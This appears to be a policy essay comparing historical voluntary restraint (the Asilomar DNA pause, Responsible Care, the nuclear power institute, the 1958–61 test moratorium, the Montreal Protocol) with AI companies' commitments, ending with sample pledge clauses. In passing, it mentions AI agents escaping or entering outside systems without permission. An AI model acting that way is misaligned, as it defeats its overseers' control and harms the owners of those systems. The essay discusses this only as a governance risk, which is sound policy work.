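| Recombinant DNA research, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Postponing two types of experiment | None beyond scrutiny by colleagues |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 | About 180 American chemical companies | Codes of management practice | Companies assessed themselves until 2005 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | All American nuclear operators | Standards for running plants | Inspections by the institute |
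| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | No nuclear tests | Each country's own instruments |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer, from 1975 | Aerosol companies and chemical producers | Dropping the chemicals from some products; a promise to stop making them if evidence showed harm | None at first; government reports under the later treaty |

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

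In 1974 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to postpone two types of experiment that combined DNA from different organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, one type could have spread antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

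The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon required the same of the scientists they funded. The voluntary pause had led to binding rules in about two years, probably because the government already paid for the research and could withdraw the money, so it did not need a new law.

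Congress never passed a law regulating recombinant DNA research, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines because officials could revise them more easily than a statute. Scientists also lobbied, and Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates at a research conference signed a letter against Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. Legislators disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, one House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill.

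Yet the pause also created much of the demand for a law. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, the former director, recalls that town meetings, court cases and years of angry argument followed the scientists' agreement. He thought that by restraining themselves in public, scientists had risked the freedom their work depended on. People who hear experts call their own research dangerous may well ask why those experts should control it. The AI executives who called for a slower pace in September 2026 invited the same question, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill that month.

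The lack of a statute did little harm, because the danger proved smaller than scientists had feared. By 1978 officials considered the first guidelines unnecessarily strict. In 1981 they exempted research that used a weakened strain of bacteria, which was about 80 per cent of studies. Two scientists proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

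Private laboratories would have been the weak point if the danger had been real. Johnson says most companies chose to comply, whereas the National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled them to. A 1980 bill would have required companies outside the guidelines to report their work to the government, but Congress did not act on it.

State laboratories were a larger gap. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after scientists met at Asilomar. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to prohibit using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought the convention already did. Neither the scientists' voluntary restraint nor the treaty stopped the most dangerous work, which the Soviet Union was then doing in its secret biological weapons programme.

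### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989 to repair its reputation, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. The main trade association made participation a condition of membership. The programme had over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could satisfy the code on pollution by using less office paper.

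Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using government data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. Companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that did not, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some calculations members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They also warn that members might only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

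The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the main estimate, membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave a much smaller effect, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own property, while most of the harm from emissions falls on others. If so, AI companies would keep promises about escaping agents better than promises about misuse by customers.

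Responsible Care did not prevent legislation. In 1990 Congress required limits on 189 toxic air pollutants and new measures against chemical accidents. Congress was responding to pressure that had built up before the programme began, so the programme probably did little to bring about the law either.

The industry's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 gives more support to the claim that voluntary restraint leads to binding rules. The association added a code on plant security and later backed a federal security law, which Congress passed in 2006. Its members had already paid for fences and guards, and a law would make their competitors pay for them too.

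Researchers could judge the programme only because another law, passed in 1986, required plants to report their toxic emissions. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the association did not require independent certification until 2005, 16 years after the programme began.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded the institute in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The institute inspects each plant about every two years and rates how well the company runs it. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, so a bad rating embarrasses a company in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

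The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backs the institute. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute also had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety than other operators was unlikely to lose customers to them.

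The institute's training programme first delayed a binding rule and then helped to shape it. In 1982 Congress told the commission to issue regulations or guidance on training plant staff. The commission chose to rely on the institute, which was already accrediting training programmes, and published a non-binding policy statement in 1985. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had demanded mandatory requirements, and in 1993 the commission issued a rule that closely followed the institute's approach.

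The rule took 11 years, even though Congress had asked for it and the industry already had a working programme. The commission probably issued the rule because Congress had given it a duty that outsiders could enforce in court. The institute's experience had given the commission a reason not to write a rule, although it also made the rule easier to write.

### The nuclear test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

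The moratorium consisted of conditional pledges between states. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States then exploded 37 devices in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union held two more tests in early November, after which all three nuclear powers stopped.

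No inspectors checked compliance, so each country relied on its own seismographs and air samples, which could miss a small underground explosion. The terms were also loose enough that American scientists secretly carried out 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields and did not count them as tests.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 after preparing in secret, and the United States followed within two weeks. Two months after resuming, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever built.

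The same three countries signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The main causes were probably the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October and public fear of radioactive fallout. But the moratorium had started negotiations, and experts from both sides had met in 1958 to work out what instruments could detect. The treaty covered the tests each country could detect without inspectors. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

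This partial ban in turn became something of a substitute for a full one. Once the fallout stopped, the public lost interest, and both countries tested underground for decades. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has still not come into force.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The following year the American company S. C. Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by damaging the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, after many manufacturers had shown that they could do without CFCs.

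DuPont cut back its research on CFC substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed less likely. By 1986 regulation was a threat again, because a lawsuit by environmentalists had pushed the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether to restrict CFCs further. DuPont and other American producers then supported an international limit. If they faced restrictions at home, they wanted their European competitors to face them too. DuPont could also expect to profit from substitutes, which were more expensive and which few companies knew how to make.

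In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, and governments had to report production, imports and exports. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later could not sell to them either, so a country that stayed out lost most of its trading partners for CFCs. Two-thirds of the members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the decision binds all members without a new ratification. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

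In early 1988, three American senators asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise. The company refused, saying the evidence did not yet justify stopping CFC production. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel linked CFCs to a worldwide loss of ozone, DuPont announced that it would stop. The company had never specified who would judge the evidence, so it was able to judge it alone for 13 years.

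The treaty worked mainly because producers had something else to sell, expected regulation at home and feared losing foreign markets. The voluntary steps helped by showing that aerosols did not need CFCs. But the largest producer had let its research on substitutes decline when it faced no threat of regulation.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies have some of the same reasons as DuPont and the chemical industry to want their rivals bound. OpenAI complained that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and a law would place similar burdens on every company. The leading companies also share a reputation, as the chemical and nuclear companies did. Chip controls could do what trade measures did for CFCs, as long as a few friendly countries make the most advanced chips.

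The most important difference between AI and these earlier cases is that AI companies have no comparable substitute product. DuPont could sell its CFC customers another chemical. A company that gives up superintelligence can still sell weaker AI, but investors who hoped for trillions would not regard it as a replacement. AI companies also compete far more directly than American nuclear operators did, so they will be more reluctant to show one another their failures.

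Breaches would be harder to detect than in the nuclear and ozone cases. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive particles around the world. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in CFC emissions, and the following year researchers used air measurements to trace a large part of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to find and check the chips.

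Biologists could relax their guidelines because years of experiments produced no disaster, whereas AI companies learned during 2026 that their systems were more dangerous than they had assumed. Light rules that officials could easily loosen therefore suited biology much better than they suited AI.

Voluntary steps can also take years to lead to binding rules. The moratorium preceded its treaty by nearly five years, and the first voluntary steps on CFCs preceded theirs by twelve. The recombinant DNA guidelines took only about two years because the NIH could attach conditions to funding it already provided. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, but governments could attach similar conditions to their contracts with these companies.

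One of AI companies' voluntary promises became law in less than two years. Companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and California has required the largest developers to do so since January 2026. But California left out a promise that was harder to keep, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

### Terms that help a voluntary step lead on

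Companies can write their commitments in ways that make a later law more likely. The sample clauses below are short, and a real commitment would need fuller definitions.

Publishing measurements lets outsiders judge whether a commitment works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because plants had to report their emissions, whereas the nuclear institute keeps its ratings private. The figures should cover failures as well as effort, and every company should calculate them the same way.

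> Every three months, the company will publish how many times its AI agents entered an outside system without permission and how long the company took to notice each case. An outside auditor will check the figures against the company's records.

An expiry date stops everyone from treating a temporary promise as a permanent solution. The White House commitments of 2023 had no fixed end date and were to last until regulation covered the same issues, so nobody ever had to decide what to do if regulation did not come. But competitors who know when a commitment expires can also prepare to race. When Eisenhower's pledge not to test nuclear weapons ran out at the end of 1959, the testing moratorium continued with even less to bind the countries observing it. A commitment should therefore continue past its expiry date unless the company openly decides to end it.

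> This commitment comes up for review on 31 December 2027. It will continue for another year unless the company publishes its reasons for ending it at least 90 days before that date. It ends earlier if a law imposes the same duties.

A company could also promise to support a law with the same terms as its commitment. Many biologists who had accepted voluntary restraint later opposed legislation, and Anthropic's lobbyists reportedly promoted a draft that would have overridden some state laws while Amodei was calling for federal rules. Legislators may add something harmful to a bill that contains the commitment, so a company can't reasonably promise to support every such bill, but it can promise to support the provision itself and to make its objections in public.

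> The company will publicly support any bill that would require all developers of comparable models to meet the terms of this commitment. If it opposes other parts of the bill, it will publish its reasons and any amendments it proposes. It will not pay other organisations to oppose the terms it has accepted here.

Legislators can copy a commitment more easily if it says who must do what, and when. The nuclear commission could base its rule on the institute's training programme because the programme already had standards and a procedure for accrediting companies. A waiting period is easier to turn into law than Responsible Care's call for "ongoing reduction" of waste or the White House accord's "critical areas", which are both too vague for a regulator to enforce.

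> A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must not use it to develop a more capable model until 60 days after training ends. The developer must record the date training ends and give inspectors access to the training records.

Finally, a conditional pledge should take effect when rivals meet its condition, without further consent from the company. DuPont's promise shows the risk of letting the company decide whether the condition has been met. The pledge should name the rivals, say what they must do, and have someone other than the company judge whether they have done it. If the pledge requires every rival to act, any one of them can block it, so requiring fewer may work better.

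> The company will start no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months once any two of the four developers named in the annex have made the same pledge and admitted the same evaluator. The evaluator will decide whether they have done so, and the six months will begin on the day it publishes its decision.

Matching pledges of this kind carry the same antitrust risk as any other agreement to pause. A company could reduce that risk by having its pledge take effect only after a government order, but it would then have to wait for the government to act.
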